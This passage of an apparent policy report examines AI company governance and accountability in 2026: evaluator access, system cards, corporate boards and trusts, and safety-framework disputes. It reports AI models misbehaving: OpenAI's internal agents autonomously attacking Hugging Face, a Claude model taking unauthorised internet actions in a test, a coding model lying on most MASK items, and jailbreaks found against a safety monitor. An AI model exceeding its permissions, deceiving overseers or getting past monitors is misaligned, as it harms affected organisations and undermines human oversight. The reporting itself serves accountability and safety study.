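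Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions. Readers who never see the secret material can therefore learn from someone outside the companies whether it would have changed those conclusions.

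Outside evaluation works only if the evaluators see enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, so companies have to decide what counts as appropriate.

The examination of the Hugging Face attack had this weakness. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The two organisations received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and produced a 91-page analysis. METR thanked OpenAI and called this "an excellent precedent".

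METR and Redwood had unusually deep access, and a narrow scope probably helped them publish within weeks. But that scope covered the attack and left out May and June, when OpenAI's staff saw the early warnings. The two organisations could explain what the agents did, but they had little opportunity to check OpenAI's account of who had known about it. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused any of their requests for information.

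Evaluators who work by invitation may also hesitate to complain, since the company can decline to invite them again. The three dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end or restrict its work with METR. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators permanent access, which should make it harder to limit an investigation to one week.

Governments can require companies by law to share information, but so far they have required little. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Most of the law's definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and the attack caused none of these. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, later asked California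 to strengthen it (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

Large developers must also regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. This could help with dangers that arise before launch, which a system card would reveal too late. The state's public-records law does not require it to release these assessments, incident reports or whistleblowers' reports. The exemption keeps dangerous details from attackers, but it also prevents journalists from using that law to check whether a company's assessment was thorough.

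A government that runs its own tests depends less on what companies choose to report. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The institute saw this itself, so it did not need Anthropic to disclose it.

### What the public can read

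Most people have to rely on what a company publishes, especially the system card. In 2025, three leading companies launched important models without one.

| Model | Launch | System card | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, about three weeks late | The launch was "experimental", and a card would follow when the model became generally available |
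| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model", so it would not get a separate card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, six weeks late | No public explanation at launch. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities |

Paying subscribers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day, and Google opened it to everyone with a free account within a week. Google's explanation would be convincing for a trial with a few hundred testers, but not for a release this wide. Calling the model "experimental" did not reduce the number of people who could misuse it. Google said it had tested the model before launch, so it could presumably have published at least a summary of the results.

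OpenAI had a better case for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. It published a card for o3, a more capable model, in the week GPT-4.1 launched, and a full report on every minor model would take up time that safety staff could spend on testing. But OpenAI itself decided which models were minor, and without a card, customers could not check that decision. In xAI's case, outsiders could not tell for six weeks how the company had tested Grok 4 or what it had found. Customers needed any bad results at launch, and xAI had nothing obvious to gain by withholding good ones.

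None of these explanations was about attackers or trade secrets. Google and OpenAI relied on labels they had chosen themselves, "experimental" and "not a frontier model".

System cards cover one model at a time, whereas *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares how much companies disclose overall. The researchers gave each of 13 companies one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfied, such as disclosing where its training data came from and how people use its model. Companies could submit their own information, and the researchers searched public documents for information about those that did not.

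The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, finished in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

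The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change, because the researchers introduced new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The index also measures openness, not safety. IBM could publish everything about a modest model, while a company with a more dangerous model might have excellent safeguards and not disclose them. Still, IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose most of what the index covers and stay in business.

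Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used their models and with what effects. Rivals could learn something from the first two, so secrecy about them is partly legitimate. Secrecy about the effects on users is harder to justify, since a company could publish the number of serious complaints without revealing how it built the model.

SB 53 now requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they launch it, so a delay like Grok 4's could be illegal. But the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which is one of the figures companies are most reluctant to disclose. If a company launched a model without a report and said the model was too small to need one, outsiders would have trouble proving otherwise.

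## Can a board or trust speak for the public inside a company?

Outsiders see little of what happens inside an AI company, so it matters whether anyone inside has the job of protecting them. At an ordinary company nobody has that job, because shareholders elect the directors and would probably replace any who regularly gave up profit for the public's sake. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to change this by giving some control of the business to people whose first duty is to the public.

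### A legal form that permits caution

Both companies are public benefit corporations, businesses with a public purpose written into their charters. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance this purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of other people the company materially affects.

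Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests too. They have similar protection if they delay a profitable AI model.

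But the form does little to make directors cautious if they don't want to be. They must balance three interests, but the law doesn't specify how much weight each one gets, so they can justify almost any decision. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital that lost its computers to an AI-assisted attack could not sue the developer for breaching this duty. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Existing listed companies of this kind, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic and offer little guidance.

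OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore added bodies that are supposed to hold the business to its purpose.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can block | What it is told | Who can enforce its duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | The board itself | A change of mission, a sale of the business, new shares that carry votes for directors. It can also dismiss the business's directors | Much of what the business's board knows, since many people sit on both | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
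| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | The release of any model | Its chair receives everything that the business's directors receive | The same attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Mostly nothing directly. It elects four of the seven directors, and must approve risk reports that lean heavily on what rivals are doing | Notice of actions that could greatly alter the company, and matters on which managers want advice | Under the original terms, the company and large, long-standing shareholders |

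### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Helen Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. She said the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so it could not tell how well they worked or what needed to change.

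OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and its managers may simply not have thought a preview needed the board's attention. Toner conceded that Altman could offer a harmless-sounding explanation for any single case. Her complaint about safety processes is more serious, because a board meant to put the public first needs accurate information about those processes whatever the company is launching.

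Toner said that in October 2023 two executives told directors that they could not trust Altman either, and sent screenshots to support their claims. She added that both had since played down what they said. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written the independent directors a long memo criticising Altman. He had relied heavily on material from another executive, Mira Murati. He also thought the board was inexperienced and had rushed the process. His testimony supports Toner's claim that the distrust reached senior management, but it also suggests that the board acted partly on second-hand evidence.

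The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". It had told almost nobody beforehand except its lawyers, because the directors expected him to do everything he could to stop them. Microsoft, a major investor, then announced it was hiring him, and many employees threatened to follow him there. Four days after the dismissal, he was set to return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

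Toner gave several reasons for the reversal. Employees heard that either Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing or the company would be destroyed. Some were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, and others didn't want their team to break up. She also said people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Employees may equally have thought the board was wrong, especially since it had explained so little to them.

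Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, answered Toner by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. OpenAI's summary of the review added that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it.

The review and Toner disagree less than Taylor's reply implies. Toner also says that the directors acted because they could no longer believe Altman. But as chief executive, he was their main source of information about the company. If they could not rely on what he told them about safety tests, they could not oversee safety, even if no particular product worried them.

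OpenAI's old board had legal powers as strong as any that AI companies have since given to such a body. It lost because the company's value lay in its employees and in the computing power that investors paid for, and both could go elsewhere. A later board with the same powers would face the same threat, though it might do better if it prepared a successor and explained its reasons.

### What the attorneys general secured

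OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. Under state law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI dropped that plan and proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Both officials allowed the new version in October 2025, with conditions.

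The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of the business but appoints all of its directors. On matters of safety and security, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the law for other public benefit corporations, which requires directors to balance the two. But it would not settle every dispute, because a director could sincerely argue that releasing a useful model quickly serves the mission.

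The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets all of OpenAI's safety thresholds. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety. The committee can therefore stop a launch that the chief executive has approved, which OpenAI's internal safety advisers cannot do. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, counted this power and the mission-only rule as the restructuring's two "silver linings".

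The committee may still learn of a problem too late. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the business's board and receives all the information its directors receive. That would not have helped in November 2022, when, on Toner's account, the directors received nothing. The committee also has authority to review OpenAI's safety practices, so it could question employees directly. How well this works depends on how often the committee questions them and how freely they feel they can answer.

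Another weakness is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general tried to limit the problem. Kolter may not sit on the business's board, and Delaware required at least one more director to serve only the Foundation within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the business's board meetings without a vote. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duty to the mission, but the business's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give that training.

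California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a sale of control, a change to the business's mission or a reduction in the Foundation's own rights. The notice requirement doesn't cover the release of a dangerous model. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, so his staff can ask about safety, though they would need to know what to ask. Bonta also has interests besides safety. The first condition in the memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and the preamble mentions the thousands of jobs the company has created there.

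In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, which supports his conclusion.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which was never a charity and had no nonprofit parent, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that pays nothing but lets it elect directors. Under the original plan, it would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now chooses four of seven.

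When Anthropic prepared to sell its shares, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats and so lacked a majority, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Shareholders had elected the other three directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president; and an investor. The chief executive had the deciding say in a tied vote, so while the seat stayed empty, Dario Amodei could have prevailed over the trust's directors if the other two directors elected by shareholders supported him.

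The share sale in November 2026 gave the seven co-founders control of 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. This protects them from investors who might want faster launches, but equally from investors who might want more caution, for example because they fear lawsuits.

The board also has a check on the trust. One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's plans. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on that committee and can therefore help challenge the trust's choices. Companies listed on Nasdaq normally need independent directors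 in that role, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees may vote for caution over speed, since many join Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they also own shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against a board that was meant to represent the public.

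Critics had long suspected that the trust was weaker than it looked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the share sale, pointed out that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust as enormously influential and able to block important decisions, but also noted that its terms were undisclosed. Because the terms are secret, observers can reasonably disagree this widely about how much power the trust has.

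The trust has mostly indirect influence over release decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a launch was reckless, they could advise against it, and if managers ignored them, they could replace directors. That might take weeks, and the model would be in use by then. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studied the filing, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave decisions about dangerous models to the board.

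Whether the trust can speak for the public then depends on who the trustees are. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones, and trustees now elect their own successors. In October 2026 there were four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

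Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the trust's design, though nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company while he was a trustee. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, but a trustee who might later want a job there has such an interest. A ban on employment for several years after a trustee leaves would close the gap, but it would also deter some good candidates.

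### Who can enforce a promise to humanity?

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argues that these structures address only half of the problem. They try to shield directors from investors, but nobody makes sure that the directors then pursue the public purpose. He asks who has good reasons, financial incentives and enough power to enforce that purpose.

He thinks a contract cannot adequately protect the public's interest. It could ban particular transactions, such as selling assets to a profit-making firm, but it cannot specify which chief executive to hire, when to dismiss one, or how to balance safety and business in unforeseen situations. A company bound by enough rules to cover such cases could not compete in a fast-moving field. The directors therefore keep wide discretion, and the public has to rely on their character, which outsiders can seldom judge.

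The law offers little help either. Usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and Tallarita considers them too busy and understaffed to do so. The OpenAI review is partial evidence against him, since Jennings spent a year on it and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. California can now also charge the Foundation for experts who help it review major transactions, which directly addresses the staff shortage. But a restructuring is a large, public event that needs approval. Tallarita's pessimism seems better founded for ordinary release decisions, which come every few months and don't need an attorney general's approval.

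Musk's lawsuit was a private person's attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He asked the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial in Oakland, an advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026. The trial ended without reaching the merits, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, so no court has decided whether OpenAI kept to its founding purpose.

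Soon after Musk first sued, Tallarita identified weaknesses in the suit that were unrelated to deadlines. It was unclear whether the "founding agreement" Musk relied on was a contract. Even if it was, its promise to develop AI for the public benefit "when applicable" left the board to decide when the promise applied. Musk also had to guess at much of what had happened inside the company.

As a remedy, Tallarita wants AI companies to be as open as listed companies about their ownership, executive pay and major contracts. Anthropic's share sale has brought about some of this openness, and several of the limits on its trust became widely known only through the filing. He also wants companies to give outsiders legal powers to enforce the social purpose and strong incentives to use those powers. A company could, for instance, promise a large payment to anyone who proved to an arbitrator that it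 had released a model in breach of its own safety framework.

Rivals and bounty hunters have their own interests. Musk owned a competing AI company and stood to gain from damaging OpenAI whether or not his complaint was justified. Tallarita accepts that outsiders will be ambitious and borrows James Madison's idea that rival ambitions can check one another. The plan works only if the arbitrator can tell a justified complaint from a merely self-serving one, which requires clearer rules than most safety frameworks contain. Tallarita admits that the problem may be insoluble.

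### Whose view of the risk counts?

Even honest trustees with plenty of information and power would make decisions for people who never chose them. As chair of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke made decisions that affected the whole economy without being elected, but a president nominated him, the Senate confirmed him, and Congress could question him or change the law he worked under. As an Anthropic trustee, he answers to no elected official.

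*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies tests from political theory to AI governance. One is whether those in charge justify their decisions with reasons that the people affected could accept. Another is whether those people have a practical way to challenge, review and override decisions. A trust could pass the first test by publishing its reasons. Anthropic's trust would still fail the second, because a person harmed by a model cannot vote against a trustee or appeal to anyone above the trust.

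The public also disagrees about how much risk to accept. A patient with an incurable disease may want a powerful research model released this month, despite some danger. A hospital manager who has just recovered from a cyberattack may prefer to wait a year. A trustee who promises to act for humanity's long-term benefit could side with either. All four of Anthropic's trustees in October 2026 had their main posts in American institutions, although a misused model could harm people anywhere.

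A board would hardly need a public mandate to stop a launch that posed one of the worst dangers. Few people, for example, would accept a serious risk of a man-made pandemic in return for an earlier launch. A board needs a mandate more when it weighs a small, uncertain risk against a large benefit, as it does in most release decisions.

Companies have occasionally asked the public directly how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It later took a principle on respect for disability rights from this exercise and added it to the rules it used to train its Claude 3 models. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries and revised some passages of its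 published guidelines on model behaviour where respondents' views differed from its own.

Public input changed something in both cases, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. They asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to release a risky model or how long to test it. Questions about release and testing would be harder to put to a thousand volunteers because much of the evidence is confidential. A company could still describe a hypothetical case and ask how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. The answers would give directors some evidence of what the public wants.

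### Have these structures changed any decisions?

Defenders of these structures can reply that a board or trust can be useful without representing the public perfectly. It may be enough if it slows down a bad decision or lets a director resist investors without being sued. A board that loses an argument may still force managers to explain themselves. Much of this influence would be invisible, because managers who expect the Safety and Security Committee to object may fix a problem before the committee meets.

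OpenAI's abandoned restructuring plan is the best-documented case. Because OpenAI was a charity, two elected officials could make it keep the nonprofit in control and give a safety committee the power to halt releases. If it had not begun as a nonprofit, it could have reorganised without answering to anyone who represented the public. The structure worked by giving outsiders a legal right to intervene. The nonprofit's own board deserves less of the credit, because it was overseeing the business when OpenAI made its original proposal.

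Anthropic may provide a second case. It became a listed company on 19 November 2026, 11 days before Amodei announced the pause in general releases. At an ordinary company, directors who withheld their main new products so soon after selling shares might have faced angry investors with the votes to replace them. Anthropic's investors had no such votes, and its legal purpose gave the directors a defence in court. But Amodei is a founder and the chief executive, so the structure protected a decision that management wanted to make. The trust has not yet publicly faced the harder case, in which management wants to launch and the trustees want to wait.

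## Have companies done what they said they would?

AI companies have kept many of their promises to publish policies, support research or reward people who report flaws. There is more dispute over whether they have kept promises that could have delayed a launch. Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models without meeting the conditions in their own safety frameworks, and each company has said that the condition did not apply or that it had already met it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have held back some models, or certain model abilities, that they could have sold.

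### Eight promises and thirty questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company invites outsiders to attack its models and whether it takes steps to protect children. They then looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024.

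The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple signed only in July 2024 and had five months left to show results. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had taken the measure in question, so not disclosing a measure counted the same as not taking it. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company secures the weights against hackers, watches for insiders who might steal them, and limits which staff can access them. A company that described adequate precautions in a blog post could score 100%, while a company with better precautions would score 0% if it published nothing about them.

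Companies averaged only 17% on this promise, together earning about eight of the 48 points available. Those points all came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the other eleven companies earned none. Their scores are weak evidence that the eleven guard their models badly. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, any company has good reason not to tell thieves about its defences, and only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Still, five companies found something safe to disclose, and Wang and colleagues think companies could generally reveal more without harming their security or their business.

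The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analyses, so the report that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received its promised computing power could not lower OpenAI's score. A company that was already attacking its own models before 2023 could earn a point by continuing, so a point doesn't show that the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of future commitments report after six months on what they have done about each promise, partly so that outsiders can see whether signing made a difference.

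The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check. Twenty companies have signed, but METR had counted only twelve published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight signatories were missing from its count a year and a half after the summit. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the draft consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises and has brought several alleged violations to light.

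Publishing a framework requires little of a company, but following it can mean missing a launch date. The three disputes below all concern models that went on sale.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High threshold, but took the precaution because it could not rule it out. Sam Altman was less guarded, writing that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

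Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for strong protection of the model's weights and safeguards against misuse by customers. It also calls for safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model on a large scale internally. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

OpenAI did set up safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and asked for proof of identity from customers who often used its riskier hacking abilities. OpenAI largely decided for itself whether these measures were good enough. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past a safeguard, and found six that worked completely against OpenAI's automated monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another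 in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the testers' discoveries should not block the launch, because the monitor was only one of several layers of protection. It deserves credit for publishing these results, which readers can use to question its decision.

The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put the safeguards against misalignment in place. OpenAI had itself raised the issue in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

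The wording mostly favours the critics. OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" only in the column that explains the danger. The column that lists the required safeguards does not include that condition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Another table in the same document gives OpenAI some support. It lists possible responses to long-range autonomy, including requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities in any area. Because OpenAI listed this as a response to autonomy, it could be read as covering only models that have autonomy. But in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, the online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the things a High rating in cybersecurity would trigger, though it added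 the word "probably". The critics' reading was therefore the natural one even before the dispute, though not quite certain.

A bigger weakness in OpenAI's defence is that, even on its own reading, it needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied instead on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks at a computer terminal, and on its own experts' judgement. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The security company Irregular found that the model could not solve any of its challenges that involved planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. But OpenAI's own hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work.

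OpenAI assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed that the model had too little autonomy to matter even though it could not properly measure autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, it would have needed the extra safeguards, which it conceded it did not have. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate if the requirement applied.

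The dispute could have legal consequences, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and said its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary. OpenAI could easily have corrected the sentence before the launch, but instead it announced its interpretation on the day it needed to rely on it.

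The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts said the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not say whether they had and referred to a review still in progress. Johnston acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute the experts' view, because a Critical model must find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack may not have been severe enough.

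GPT-5.3-Codex was not involved in that attack, so the attack does not prove that the model's launch was unsafe. But the attack came from models with strong hacking skills that OpenAI was running internally, and the disputed safeguards address a similar danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring every training run and test in which its models used tools. OpenAI later said that the safeguards it applied to customers' use at the time would have prevented the attack.

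### Deep Think and the duty to test again

A week after OpenAI's launch, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on difficult problems. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. At the time, Google's framework called for a new risk assessment if an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

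The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on the newer model all along, and that the public had been using an unannounced model for a week.

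Google's rule concerned performance, so the argument that Deep Think ran on an older model does not fit it well. A score nearly three times as high is hard to call immaterial. In February, the rule also had no exception for harmless improvements, though skill at puzzles may have little to do with skill at making weapons.

Google's statement about further evaluations is a much better defence. The clause required Google to assess the model again, but the Midas Project had asked about publication. Google kept its promise if the new evaluations covered the severe risks in the framework, even though it told the public very little about how, but not if they were routine checks for offensive answers. Google could have settled the matter by naming the tests or by saying which model Deep Think was using. The Midas Project's conclusion about the model rests mainly on the timing of the two launches.

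Two months later, on 17 April, Google narrowed this duty to improvements that it believes could undermine its earlier safety reasoning. That wording would make it much easier for Google to defend the Deep Think launch against outsiders who thought they had caught a violation in February, though Google may have had other reasons for the change.

### xAI's limit on lying

A commitment with a numerical limit should be easier to check. In the framework it published in August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models will say things they believe to be false. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. Gallagher reports that this model lied 71.9% of the time.

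xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. There is some sense in this. A programmer who wants a faulty function repaired will seldom press the model to deceive anyone, so the benchmark may be a poor guide to how the model behaves at work. But the rule, as Gallagher describes it, has no exception for coding models. If xAI thought it needed one, it could have written it into the framework a week earlier, when the model was presumably almost ready.

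The exception is also questionable on its merits. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. Honesty matters in coding too, because an agent that falsely reports that its program passed every test could mislead the people who rely on it.

This looks like the clearest breach of the three. OpenAI and Google could point to an awkward sentence or an undisclosed test, but xAI set a numerical threshold and then released a model that did not meet it. xAI could not dispute how honest the model was, so it argued about which models the threshold covered.

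xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, one percentage point inside the limit. xAI had therefore met its target, but the target was low. A model can deceive people in almost half of the test cases and still pass.

In all three disputes, the company adopted the interpretation that let it go ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first safety policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He was explaining why the company had dropped its promise to pause, which gave him a reason to stress the drawbacks of strict rules, but few people have seen that pressure more closely.

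The Midas Project looks for violations, so its list doesn't show how often companies follow their rules without dispute. Three disputed launches in six months could be most of the launches where following a rule was inconvenient, or only a small share of them.

### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI also provides the best-documented cases of restraint.

| What OpenAI held back in 2026 | The rule behind the decision | What it gave up |
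|---|---|---|
| Training of its newest models, after the attack on Hugging Face in July | It named no threshold | Two weeks of training on models meant for release. Its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September | The Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Several weeks of sales, and at first most sales of the model's advanced hacking abilities |
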